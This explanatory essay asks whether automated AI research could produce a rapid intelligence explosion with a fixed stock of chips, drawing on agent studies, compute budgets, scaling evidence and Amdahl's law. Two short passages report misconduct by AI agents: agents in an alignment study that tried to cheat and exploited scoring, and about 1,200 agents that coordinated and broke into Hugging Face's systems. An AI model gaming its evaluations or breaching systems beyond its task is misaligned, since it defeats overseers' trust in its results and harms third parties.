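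Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it overstates how well they typically did. Those attempts took only about 75 hours on a single chip. Labor was the scarce input, so the study shows what agents can do when experiments need little compute. In a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, compute would be scarce and labor abundant.

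The agents also invented little. They mostly refined published techniques, and 98% of their methods against flattery were versions of a single one. Two other agents were allowed to use only methods that an AI judge rated as novel. The judge scored their ideas as more original than the human researchers' ideas, and they sometimes got better results. On average, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better or worse than 30 that did not. The system of shared surveys, rankings and written proposals is itself a research method for abundant labor, but people designed it.

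One of Anthropic's tests used a much larger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its usual safety training. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods of correcting it in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, against 72% for the released model. That method used about 2,000 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. If that holds up, it is an example of researchers replacing compute with better choices. But Anthropic measured success with its own tests and didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training.

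These agents also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 work sessions. In an earlier Anthropic study, agents looked for ways to train a strong AI model under the supervision of a weak one. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that those agents recovered 97% of the performance gap but also found ways to exploit the scoring. A developer that lets agents redesign its research would therefore have to spend some of the time it saves checking their results.

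METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun was less favorable to agents. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. Below that budget, the agent makes more progress for the same money. From interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, METR estimated that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave agents based on six AI models 32 chips and up to $10,000 each, for runs of up to five days. The agents started from a record set in March 2026, and none of the models showed knowledge of later records.

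The best two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, as much as one or two typical human contributions. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% and 50% of those gains. He described their work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced some 650 variants of its solution, most of which differed only in a few settings.

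In most runs, experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost, so a run that used its full budget spent at least $7,000 on them, while one human contributor spent about $3,000 on all 18 of his records. METR attributes the high cost to its own setup, which gave the agents constant access to many chips. It thinks a better setup would cut costs but not find much larger gains. But the agents did not economize on compute when they weren't forced to, and they would have to in an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips.

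These horizons are very uncertain. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if people need only $1,000 to make training 1% faster, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. METR also tested agents working alone, and people working with agents might do much better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that newer models could change these results.

### When the easy gains run out

The two studies differ partly in their starting points. Chen and colleagues gave their agents untreated models, while METR gave its agents a program that skilled people had been improving for almost two years. Cunningham and Shetty have a model in which this matters a great deal. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree and AI agents to robots that pick quickly but reach only the lower branches. The share of apples still on the tree is

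λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H),

where λ is the share that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are how quickly each finds apples for a given amount of money.

Suppose there are 100 improvements, agents can find 50 of them, and a dollar spent on agents searches ten times as fast as a dollar spent on people. Agents find more improvements per dollar until they have found 44 of their 50. At that point people find just as many per dollar, because they can also look for the other 50. A thousand times as many agents would find the last six almost at once and then find nothing more. The model predicts a jump in progress with each new generation of AI, followed by a return to the human pace.

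Agents' results in AI research fit this pattern fairly well. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on a small training program. It tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together improved the program by roughly 11%. Karpathy called the gains real but not groundbreaking. METR judged all four speedrun records credited partly to AI systems by April 2026 to be shallow or moderate, but it also found them much like recent human contributions, so these four cases are weak evidence. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that agents in March 2026 could do about a week of professional work, and in another about a month, though they acknowledge that this is a loose reading of the evidence.

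In the model, the redesign during the adaptation period has two parts. Agents could very quickly apply known techniques more thoroughly and adjust them to the new mix of labor and compute, and adding more agents would help. If the rest needs ideas the agents can't find, adding more would not help, and that part would proceed at the pace of the people or better AI systems that can find them. If agents could do only half of the redesign, the whole would then take at least half as long as before, however many agents there were.

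This objection is weaker against Davidson's scenario, because that scenario starts when AI systems can do everything a human researcher can. In the apple-picking model, λ is then 1, so agents would reach every improvement that people could have found, and the question would be how quickly. But less capable agents are already making the easy improvements, so a larger share of the remaining redesign would be difficult by the time full automation arrives.

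Agents' reach also grows. In a second version of the model, each generation of AI picks all the apples it can reach, and the harvest determines how high the next generation can reach. If agents gain a little reach, the extra apples they pick extend their successors' reach. Progress sustains itself if that extension is larger than the original gain, and dies out if it is smaller. The outcome depends on how densely the apples hang just above the agents' present reach, which nobody has measured.

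Cunningham and colleagues also expect spurts of growth rather than steady acceleration, with the largest gains where checking a result takes little time and compute. Agents can test a better prompt or a faster way of running a finished model in minutes, while a new model architecture may need a large training run. They roughly calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests of AI models, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure since coding agents arrived at around 9% and say it has been rising.

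## The compute needed to test new research methods

A research method that saves compute is useful only if it gives the right answers, and checking whether it does usually takes compute. For example, a team that tests changes to a training algorithm in runs a hundredth the size of the largest training run might want to use runs a thousandth the size of the largest instead, so that each test uses a tenth as much compute. To check whether the smaller runs give the right answers, the team has to test some changes at the smaller size and then train larger models with the same changes, which uses compute that the team hoped to save.

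Extra researchers can propose new methods within hours, but they don't directly relieve the shortage of compute for testing them, because the developer has the same chips as before.

Developers can test some methods with very little compute by using records of past runs. For example, researchers can check a rule for stopping unpromising runs early by looking up whether it would have stopped any run that later succeeded. But the records cover only the experiments that people chose to run, with the algorithms of the time, so they are a poor guide to algorithms that nobody has yet trained at large scale.

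### Whether small runs predict large ones

Most ways of saving compute rely on small runs, so researchers mainly need to check whether small-scale results predict large-scale ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, researchers need to test it at only one scale. If the saving changes with scale, they need to test it at several scales and work out how it changes. They don't know beforehand which case applies.

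Extrapolating from small runs also magnifies measurement errors. Suppose a change to a training algorithm saves 20% of the compute in runs at 0.1% of the largest size, and 30% in runs at 1%. If the saving keeps growing by ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, it will be 50% at full size. But if each measurement is typically off by 5 points, the forecast will typically be off by 18. If the researchers start from runs ten times smaller, the typical error rises to 25 points, and halving that error takes four times as many runs. Very small runs use so little compute that repeating them may still take less in total than using the larger ones, provided that the trend really is a straight line.

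### What ten tests would cost

Suppose that testing one method takes 20 runs that each use 1% of the compute of a frontier training run (one of the developer's largest), and 2 runs that each use 10%. The 20 small runs let the researchers try several settings and repeat the comparison with the old method. The 2 larger runs show whether the result holds at ten times the compute. Together, the 22 runs use 40% of the compute of one frontier run.

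*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about 10% went to the final training runs of released models. If one frontier run uses that 10% and experiments use the rest, the developer has enough compute for experiments equivalent to nine frontier runs a year. Testing one method then uses about 16 days of the compute budget, and testing ten uses more than five months of it, even if the tests run side by side.

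The table shows how the result changes with one assumption at a time. It ignores how long an individual run takes by the clock.

| Change in assumptions | Testing one method | Testing ten methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 days | 5.3 months |
| Each test also needs one run at full size | 57 days | 19 months |
| Every run is a tenth as large | 1.6 days | 16 days |
| Nine methods in ten fail the small runs and go no further | 8 or 16 days | 2.9 months |
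| Ordinary experiments take three quarters of the budget | 65 days | 21 months |
| Automated researchers take half of the experimental chips | 32 days | 11 months |
| Final runs take 22.6% of research compute, not 10% | 43 days | 14 months |

The size of the runs matters most. Ten tests take about two weeks if researchers can learn what they need from runs a tenth as large, but a year and a half if they have to confirm each method at full size. Most of these tests are meant to find out whether smaller runs are good enough, so a developer can't assume the two-week figure.

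Chips that run automated researchers aren't available for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting level, so the share may still be small.

The budget of nine runs is a rough estimate. Some of the 90% went to generating synthetic data and to models that OpenAI never released, which leaves less for testing. But the 10% covers several released models, so the largest single run was smaller than the example assumes, and the budget covers more runs of that size. The figures also measure spending rather than computation, and chips sit idle more during experiments than during final runs. Denain and Wu found that final runs also took a minority of research compute spending at two Chinese developers, 22.6% at MiniMax and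 12.3% at Z.ai.

Seeing a method work elsewhere doesn't remove the cost of testing it. Those two companies trail the leading developers and can learn from them, yet they still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Epoch AI concludes that companies don't learn enough from each other to eliminate the experiments.

Better software reduces the compute needed for each test if researchers experiment on models of constant capability. If software efficiency doubles every three months, the ten tests take about three and a half months instead of more than five. If it doubles every 11 days, the median initial pace in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, they take about 38 days. The developer gets neither saving if it keeps using its efficiency gains to train more capable models with the same compute and needs to test new methods on those models.

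Some methods can also share tests. If the ten methods are rival rules for predicting large runs from small ones, the researchers can check all of them against the same 22 runs in 16 days. But automated researchers could propose thousands of such rules, and some useless ones would fit the results by luck. A rule that picks the better of two algorithms at random gets two comparisons right a quarter of the time, so about 250 out of 1,000 useless rules would pass. With ten comparisons, about one in 1,000 would pass, and with twenty, about one in a million. Ten comparisons at 10% of frontier size, all against the same baseline run, use as much compute as 1.1 frontier runs, or about 45 days of the budget, and twenty use about 85 days. The compute needed therefore grows far more slowly than the number of ideas, which helps a developer with abundant labor. However, a rule that passes these tests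 at a tenth of frontier size could still fail at full size.

### Improvements that pay off at large scale

The history of language models offers some evidence on how well small training runs predict large ones. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) examines where this gain came from and how much of it would appear in small models.

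In one study, researchers trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. For each component, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the small Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that preceded it, but the measured figure was 7.9. Researchers who test improvements one by one can therefore badly overestimate their combined effect. Testing combinations takes more compute, since even ten improvements make 45 pairs.

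Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They compared how much compute each type needed to reach a given loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much as the Transformer. The Transformer needed about 27 times as much compute to reach the lower loss as to reach the higher one.

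Loss falls faster with compute for a Transformer than for an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues assume that text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, and find that the rest of the loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. With these exponents, the Transformer's advantage (how many times more compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss) grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this advantage to about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and to hundreds by 2023.

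Most other improvements helped about as much at small scale as at large scale. A Transformer with four of its modern components replaced by older ones had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. Researchers could therefore have used a small run to estimate fairly well how much those components help at large scale.

The second big exception was a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. It favored larger models, and later researchers found that it was wrong, partly because it was based on small runs. The replacement, known as Chinchilla scaling after a 2022 model, divides additional compute more evenly. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the two rules are almost equally efficient at 10^20 operations, but the newer one needs 3.7 times less compute at 2023 levels,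 and the gap keeps widening as compute grows. An explosion would need research methods like Kaplan's rule, which use small runs to plan large ones, but the rule failed at the sizes where researchers most needed it.

Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The switch from LSTMs and the new scaling rule contribute 88% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale. Comparing growth rates, Cunningham and colleagues report that the paper found training became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale, and 1.5 times at small scale. Over ten years, those rates would give gains of about 9,500-fold and 58-fold.

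These large-scale figures are extrapolated from small runs, the largest of which used roughly 100,000 times less compute than was used in 2023. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured loss at one point within the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also say that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, because few people have worked on scaling them. They note that researchers long believed SGD, a simple training procedure, was much worse for Transformers than the standard one, until a recent study found only a small difference with the right settings.

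Still, the small experiments showed an eightfold advantage for the Transformer, which is hard to overlook. The final experiments for the whole paper took three days on eight chips of a model that Nvidia introduced in 2017. But the small runs didn't show how large the advantage would become. This matters when a developer has hundreds of promising ideas and can test only a few at large scale, because the idea that works best at large scale may rank tenth in the small tests.

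Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may even reduce performance at small scale and improve it at large scale. If their fitted curves are extended downward, they cross at around 10^13 operations, about a thousandth of the compute at which the fit begins. A laboratory limited to smaller runs would therefore have preferred the LSTM. Nobody has tested the curves that far down, but the example shows how a developer that relied only on tiny runs could discard its best idea.

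### Other evidence on predicting from small runs

Researchers disagree about how gains change with compute, even for widely used techniques. In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text passes through only part of the network, which saves compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain increased with compute. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20. These estimates come from different setups, but they vary too widely for a developer to work out from published studies how much compute a mixture-of-experts design would save in its next model.

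Other gains shrink as compute grows. Forethought also describes a paper on data filtering, which removes low-quality text before training. Filtering helped when compute was scarce, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. A developer that judged filtering by small runs would therefore throw away useful data in its largest ones.

The hardest case may be reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which Forethought thinks has probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance in recent years. The model attempts each problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. A small model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs a hundred times as many attempts per success as a model that succeeds once in ten, and it never solves some problems. Several studies have found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than larger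 ones. Forethought considers this suggestive but inconclusive, since nobody has published a curve showing how the gain from such training depends on compute. If the effect is strong, a small experiment may show no gain from a technique that works very well in a large model.

Some results from small experiments carry over to larger models, including Muon and the methods that Anthropic's agents found for correcting bad behavior. But people rarely write about a method that stopped working at a larger size, so these successes don't show how often small results fail to carry over.

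These cases suggest that small runs are a good guide to routine improvements but a poor guide to the rare changes that produced most of the historical gain. A developer could therefore adapt quickly to testing component changes with tiny experiments, but would have more trouble using them to find an advance as important as the Transformer.

### A limit on better algorithms, or a habit of researchers

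If algorithms improve mainly when developers use more compute, then a software intelligence explosion might run out of progress even if researchers had perfect methods. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues contains a simple model of this possibility. Economists usually write the capabilities of an AI system, C, as the product of algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, T:

C = A · T

With this formula, better algorithms can make up for any shortage of compute. The appendix compares it with a deliberately extreme alternative:

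C = min(A, T) · T

In this model, better algorithms (A) raise capabilities only while A is below training compute (T). Suppose T is 100 and A is 10, so capabilities (A × T) are 1,000. If researchers improve A tenfold, capabilities rise to 10,000, which is T². Further improvements in A add nothing until the developer trains with more compute. With T fixed, the size of an explosion depends on how far A was below T at the start. Nobody has measured that distance, and the units of A and T don't correspond to anything a developer could look up.

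This model limits the level of capability, whereas the compute ceiling in Davidson's note limits the pace of progress. A developer could reach T² very quickly, but could not then get past it by redesigning its research methods.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation of the same history. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their compute was growing and they were looking for ways to use it. If compute had been scarce, they would have had no reason to look for such algorithms and no way to confirm that they worked. A developer that expected its compute to stay fixed might instead find algorithms that make better and better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. If so, rapid self-improvement remains possible, but researchers would have to look for different kinds of algorithms. American energy research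 changed direction in a similar way after 1973.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives some support to this second reading, because training became more than 20 times as fast in about two years. An improvement of 1.5 times a year would have made it only a little over twice as fast. But the starting point was far from optimal, and other researchers had probably used much larger budgets to find some of the techniques the speedrun borrowed. The speedrun shows that people can quickly improve small runs when they try, but not that they could have kept going for long without new ideas from large-scale research.

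If a developer did redirect its research in this way, testing would become easier. Suppose researchers claim that a new algorithm can match the developer's best model with a tenth of the compute. They can check the claim with one run of that size, without extrapolating. If the next algorithm needs only a hundredth, its test uses a tenth as much compute as the first test. Tests of whether an algorithm gets more capability out of the full stock of chips never shrink in this way, because the final check is always a full-size run. In the feedback loop that Eth and Davidson describe, models of the same quality that need less compute are enough to let the chips run more automated researchers. Making those researchers smarter than any existing model requires a full-size test or trust in extrapolation.

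### The dispute over near-frontier experiments

Davidson argues that better software lets a fixed stock of chips run more experiments. In his note for Forethought, he considers the objection that perhaps only near-frontier experiments matter, meaning those that use a substantial fraction, say 1%, of the compute of the largest training runs. If the largest runs use as much compute as before, better software doesn't reduce the compute that near-frontier experiments need.

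In the discussion below the note, he writes this as

E = 100 · C_t / C_f

where C_t is the developer's total compute, C_f is the compute of a frontier run and E is the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Algorithmic efficiency doesn't appear in the formula. With experimental compute worth nine frontier runs, E is 900 a year, and the test of a single method in the example above uses up the equivalent of 40.

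Davidson has two replies to the objection. First, researchers might not need near-frontier experiments, because they could learn to extrapolate from runs that use smaller and smaller fractions of the developer's compute. Second, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of compute. He argues that algorithmic progress would have slowed if such experiments had been the bottleneck, but it did not slow.

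One commenter doubts that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen within individual companies. A developer that now spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million could still run 500 experiments at 0.1% of the model's size, using half as much compute as the model itself. If developers have kept buying enough compute to run near-frontier experiments, the history is consistent with those experiments being essential. Davidson replied that his impression was that developers have scaled up their largest runs faster than their supply of compute. He wrote that the largest runs would have used far less than 10% of OpenAI's compute in 2015 and that this was no longer true, but added that he wasn't confident about this.

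Denain and Wu's estimate suggests that any fall in the number of near-frontier experiments OpenAI can run has been limited. They estimate that all its final training runs in 2024 together used about 10% of its research compute, so the largest used at most 10%. If OpenAI had used the rest only for near-frontier experiments, it could have run at least 900 that year. There is no comparable estimate for 2015, so the size of any fall since then is unknown.

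Davidson's historical argument also has a problem that he doesn't discuss. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from algorithms whose advantage grew as developers trained larger models. Progress could then have continued despite a shortage of near-frontier experiments because training runs were growing. Training runs would stop growing in an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, so the past decade is weak evidence that a developer could do without near-frontier experiments during one.

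Another commenter raised a historical objection to the skeptics' position. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the number of people working on frontier AI research has grown by only three or four. If labor and compute were poor substitutes, labor should by now be an extreme bottleneck and extra compute nearly worthless, yet companies spend ever more on chips. Davidson found this a convincing argument against a low elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and raw compute. He conceded that it has much less force if compute is measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, which has changed little. Companies must then buy more and more compute just to keep the number of these experiments constant, which is consistent with their rising spending. The statistical estimate that found labor and compute to be strong complements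 also counts near-frontier experiments.

Davidson also guessed that labor, after allowing for duplicated effort and falling average quality, had grown only about tenfold in a decade. With a constant number of near-frontier experiments, an α of 0.5 and a σ of 0.71, a tenfold increase in labor makes research 2.4 times as fast. Compute would be scarcer than before, but more labor would still help, and Davidson thought this roughly matched reality. So the past is compatible with a σ as low as the skeptics suggest, if they mean substitution between labor and near-frontier experiments.

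Davidson allows that runs may become useless below some size, for example a billionth of a frontier run. The largest runs by Gundlach and colleagues were about that small, using Forethought's figure of 10^26 operations for today's largest runs, and they still showed that Transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs. However, researchers had known this for years. Finding an unknown winner among thousands of candidates at that size would be much harder, and no published study has tried it.

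A fixed stock of chips would make it easier to predict how new algorithms will behave at full scale. Until now, developers have had to make these predictions for runs larger than any they had done before. If the largest run stays the same size, every full-size run adds to what the developer knows about that scale, and researchers can compare small runs with full-size results they already have. But even a developer that used all its experimental compute for full-size runs would get only nine a year, while the same compute would be enough for 90 runs at a tenth of the size.

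## Research work that has to be done in sequence

Even a developer with enough chips for every test might not finish a redesign quickly, because some steps can't start until others finish. Researchers can't tune a rule for stopping runs early until they know which training algorithm it is for. A long training run takes weeks, however many researchers there are. When thousands of researchers divide a problem, they have to agree on who does what and then combine the results.

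### Amdahl's law

Computer designers know this problem from machines with many processors, which speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. Their rule for it, Amdahl's law, applies to research as well:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Here n is the factor by which the number of researchers increases, and s is the share of the present duration spent on steps that extra researchers can't shorten. If s is 10%, ten times as many researchers do the work 5.3 times as fast. No number of researchers can do it more than ten times as fast, because the sequential steps still take as long as before. The last column of the table gives the shortest possible time for a redesign that would take the present staff ten years.

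| Sequential share | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Upper limit | Ten-year redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 | 1 year |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 100 | 5 weeks |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 | 4 days |

Such a redesign could take two weeks, as in Davidson's fast scenario, only if the steps that extra researchers can't shorten made up less than 0.4% of the ten years.

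Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to science in general. If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the work as a whole goes only about 65% faster. He calls this analysis simplistic, partly because it assumes that the bottlenecks keep their present proportions.

Amdahl's law is also stricter than the formulas economists use. The limit on research capacity in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is the same as Amdahl's if the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is zero. With nine tenths of the tasks automated, the limit is 10 at zero elasticity and about 370 at the paper's elasticity of 0.61. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks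 are. Amdahl's law assumes the strongest possible bottlenecks, which is right for an experiment that has to finish before the next one can begin, but too pessimistic for a step that researchers can shorten or skip when they have plenty of help with other tasks.

### Faster researchers and more researchers

Some sequential work is thinking, such as interpreting one experiment before designing the next, and some is waiting for computers. Researchers who think faster shorten the thinking, but adding more researchers usually shortens neither.

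Suppose researchers spend 90% of the ten years on thinking that they can divide perfectly among themselves, 8% on thinking that they have to do in order, and 2% waiting for experiments. A developer could raise cognitive labor 900-fold, as at the start of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, by running 900 automated researchers for each human one, all thinking at human speed. The redesign would then take about a year. If the developer instead ran 30 for each human and each thought 30 times as fast, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the redesign would take about twelve weeks. Infinitely fast researchers would still need about ten weeks, because they would have to wait for experiments.

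Researchers can shorten the wait by starting an experiment before they know the result of the one it depends on. If every experiment has two possible results, running a chain of three at once takes seven experiments, one for the first step, two for the second and four for the third. A chain of ten takes 1,023. This requires extra compute, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips can't do much of it. Good predictions reduce the number of experiments needed. A researcher who guesses results correctly nine times in ten would get the first two right 81% of the time, and could then run a chain of three in the time of one with no wasted experiments.

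### How long runs and experiments take

Frontier training runs can now take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson, 2026). The paper says there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back progress. In 2025, Epoch AI found from data on 38 models that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expected the growth to stop around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months.

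A developer that trains for longer has to start with older algorithms and chips, so beyond a certain length, a longer run produces a worse model. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, the run that produces the best model by a given date lasts 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. At these rates, 1/g is 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own median estimate.

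The best length for a training run would be much shorter during an explosion. If software efficiency doubled every 11 days, the median initial pace in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the best length, 1/g, would be 16 days. A 16-day run uses about a sixteenth of the compute of an 8.6-month run on the same chips, and software improvements at that pace would make up the difference in about six weeks. On this reasoning, training time would delay progress by weeks rather than most of a year. But the calculation assumes the fast pace, and it is unclear from this how a developer would reach that pace while its first runs still took months.

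Developers could also avoid some long training runs. Chan and colleagues suggest improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or using more efficient algorithms to reach a given level of performance with less training, but say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Neither would help when researchers can confirm a new method only at full size. Three such tests, each depending on the one before, would take nine months at the present length of runs, even with unlimited chips.

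Small experiments are far shorter. The agents in Anthropic's alignment study trained their models for about 30 minutes at a time, and a record run in the NanoGPT speedrun takes less than two minutes. A hundred half-hour experiments run one after another take about two days, so sequence hardly matters for methods that researchers can test this way. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that in ordinary work at AI laboratories, it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model, and that benchmarks of agents' research skills leave this time out.

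Experiments of intermediate size are the hardest to judge, because their duration depends on how many chips the developer uses. An experiment with 1% of the compute of a three-month run takes about a day on the same cluster and about nine days on a tenth of it. If experiments could spread over any number of chips without losing efficiency, a developer short of compute would lose no time by running them in sequence, since ten experiments run one after another on the whole cluster would take as long as ten run side by side on a tenth of it each.

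Training adjusts a model in many small steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. Trammell calls this serial depth. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but he argues that only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can't buy faster ones, but it can still write better software, as the speedrun's contributors did on an unchanged set of chips.

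Nobody outside the laboratories can say which experiments would determine how fast research goes. Ord thinks it may be good policy to require leading laboratories to report how long each pass through their feedback loops takes. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much training runs and experiments slow their progress.

### Dividing and recombining the work

Trammell's report for Epoch AI begins by contrasting the production of goods with the production of ideas. A firm that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many goods by repeating what it already does, but two research teams that do the same work produce the same paper, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the extent to which this is possible parallelizability.

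In standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a billion, so adding researchers can speed up progress without limit. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. With today's tools, no number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line, which is an example of parallelization technology, would let them test many improvements at once. In Trammell's model, the effective research input is the smaller of the available research effort and the amount of effort that this technology can employ.

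A made-up example shows how his three cases differ. Suppose the first doubling of technology takes four months, and each doubling makes the next one take twice as much work but also supplies eight times as many automated researchers.

- If parallelization technology also improves at least eightfold with each doubling, developers can employ all the new researchers. The second doubling takes a quarter as long as the first, and the third a quarter as long as the second. The doublings would pile up without limit after a little over five months, just as in the standard models.
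- If it improves fourfold, half of the new researchers are surplus after the first doubling, and a larger share after each later one. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so there is still an explosion, but it takes eight months.
- If it improves only twofold, it just keeps up with the growing difficulty, and every doubling takes four months. Automation may have made progress faster, but progress doesn't accelerate.

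These examples assume that research divides perfectly up to the limit set by parallelization technology, and that compute for experiments isn't scarce.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce an explosion. He objects to inferring one, and especially its date, from algorithms having improved faster than research effort has grown. Slower improvement would have ruled out an explosion on fixed inputs in his model too. But faster improvement doesn't guarantee one, because research effort has never grown fast enough for us to see how quickly parallelization technology can follow.

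He expects a jump in coordination when machines take over from people, but he treats any later improvement as ordinary research and doesn't say how quickly automated researchers could achieve it. The limit on parallel work also applies to research on parallelization. A developer that can usefully employ only a million researchers can't raise that number by putting another nine million to work on the problem. It could reassign some of the million, which would slow its other research, or make each of them better or faster.

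Automated researchers have other advantages that don't depend on how many of them there are. Trammell mentions that they can develop better research judgment much faster than people can, and that they won't leave to found competitors. He also hopes that developers will eventually make their AI systems think more differently from one another than human colleagues do. At present, they think far more alike. He writes that a hundred copies as clever as Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Nearly all the anti-flattery methods in Anthropic's alignment study were versions of a single technique, which suggests that he is right about how alike current systems are.

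The evidence on how quickly coordination can improve is only indirect. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* quotes Anthropic's June 2025 account of a system in which several agents search for information together. Anthropic found that agents were not yet good at coordinating and delegating in real time, and that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could run in parallel than this kind of search did. The system also used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. The extra text would matter to a developer whose chips have to run both the AI researchers and their experiments.

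In *AReaL-RSI* (October 2026), teams of researcher agents that shared their experience and gave each agent a specialized role wrote code for graphics chips that ran with 1.9 to 27.5% less delay than code from agents exploring independently. Sharing without specialized roles did worse than sharing with them in all seven comparisons. According to the paper, indiscriminate sharing can make agents settle on one approach too early. These gains are useful but modest, and they come from a task where results are quick to check. They also don't show how large a team could grow before extra agents added nothing. Trammell proposes measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time.

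Agents have also organized themselves without anyone designing a way for them to do so. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident suggests that agents can set up simple ways of working together very quickly, though attacking a target is a different problem from doing research.

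### A formula for steeply diminishing returns

In the discussion below Forethought's note, Davidson offers skeptics a formula for the case where experiments have to follow one another and can't run any faster:

AI progress per week = log(1000 + L^0.5 × E^0.5)

L is cognitive labor and E is the number of near-frontier experiments the developer can run. Davidson says only that the formula would be something like this. Taken literally, it gives some progress even with no research, but subtracting log 1000 fixes that. Progress then rises almost in proportion to research effort, L^0.5 × E^0.5, while effort is far below 1,000. Far above 1,000, each tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount of progress.

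The labor needed to make progress ten times as fast with the same number of experiments depends heavily on the present level of research effort. If present effort is 100, the developer needs about 250 times its present labor. If present effort is 1,000, it needs about a million times its present labor, and a thousandfold increase makes progress only five times as fast. That is about the same speed-up as with a short-run elasticity of 0.71, although here the limit comes from the order of the work and not from a shortage of chips. If present effort is 10,000, the developer needs more than a billion billion times its present labor.

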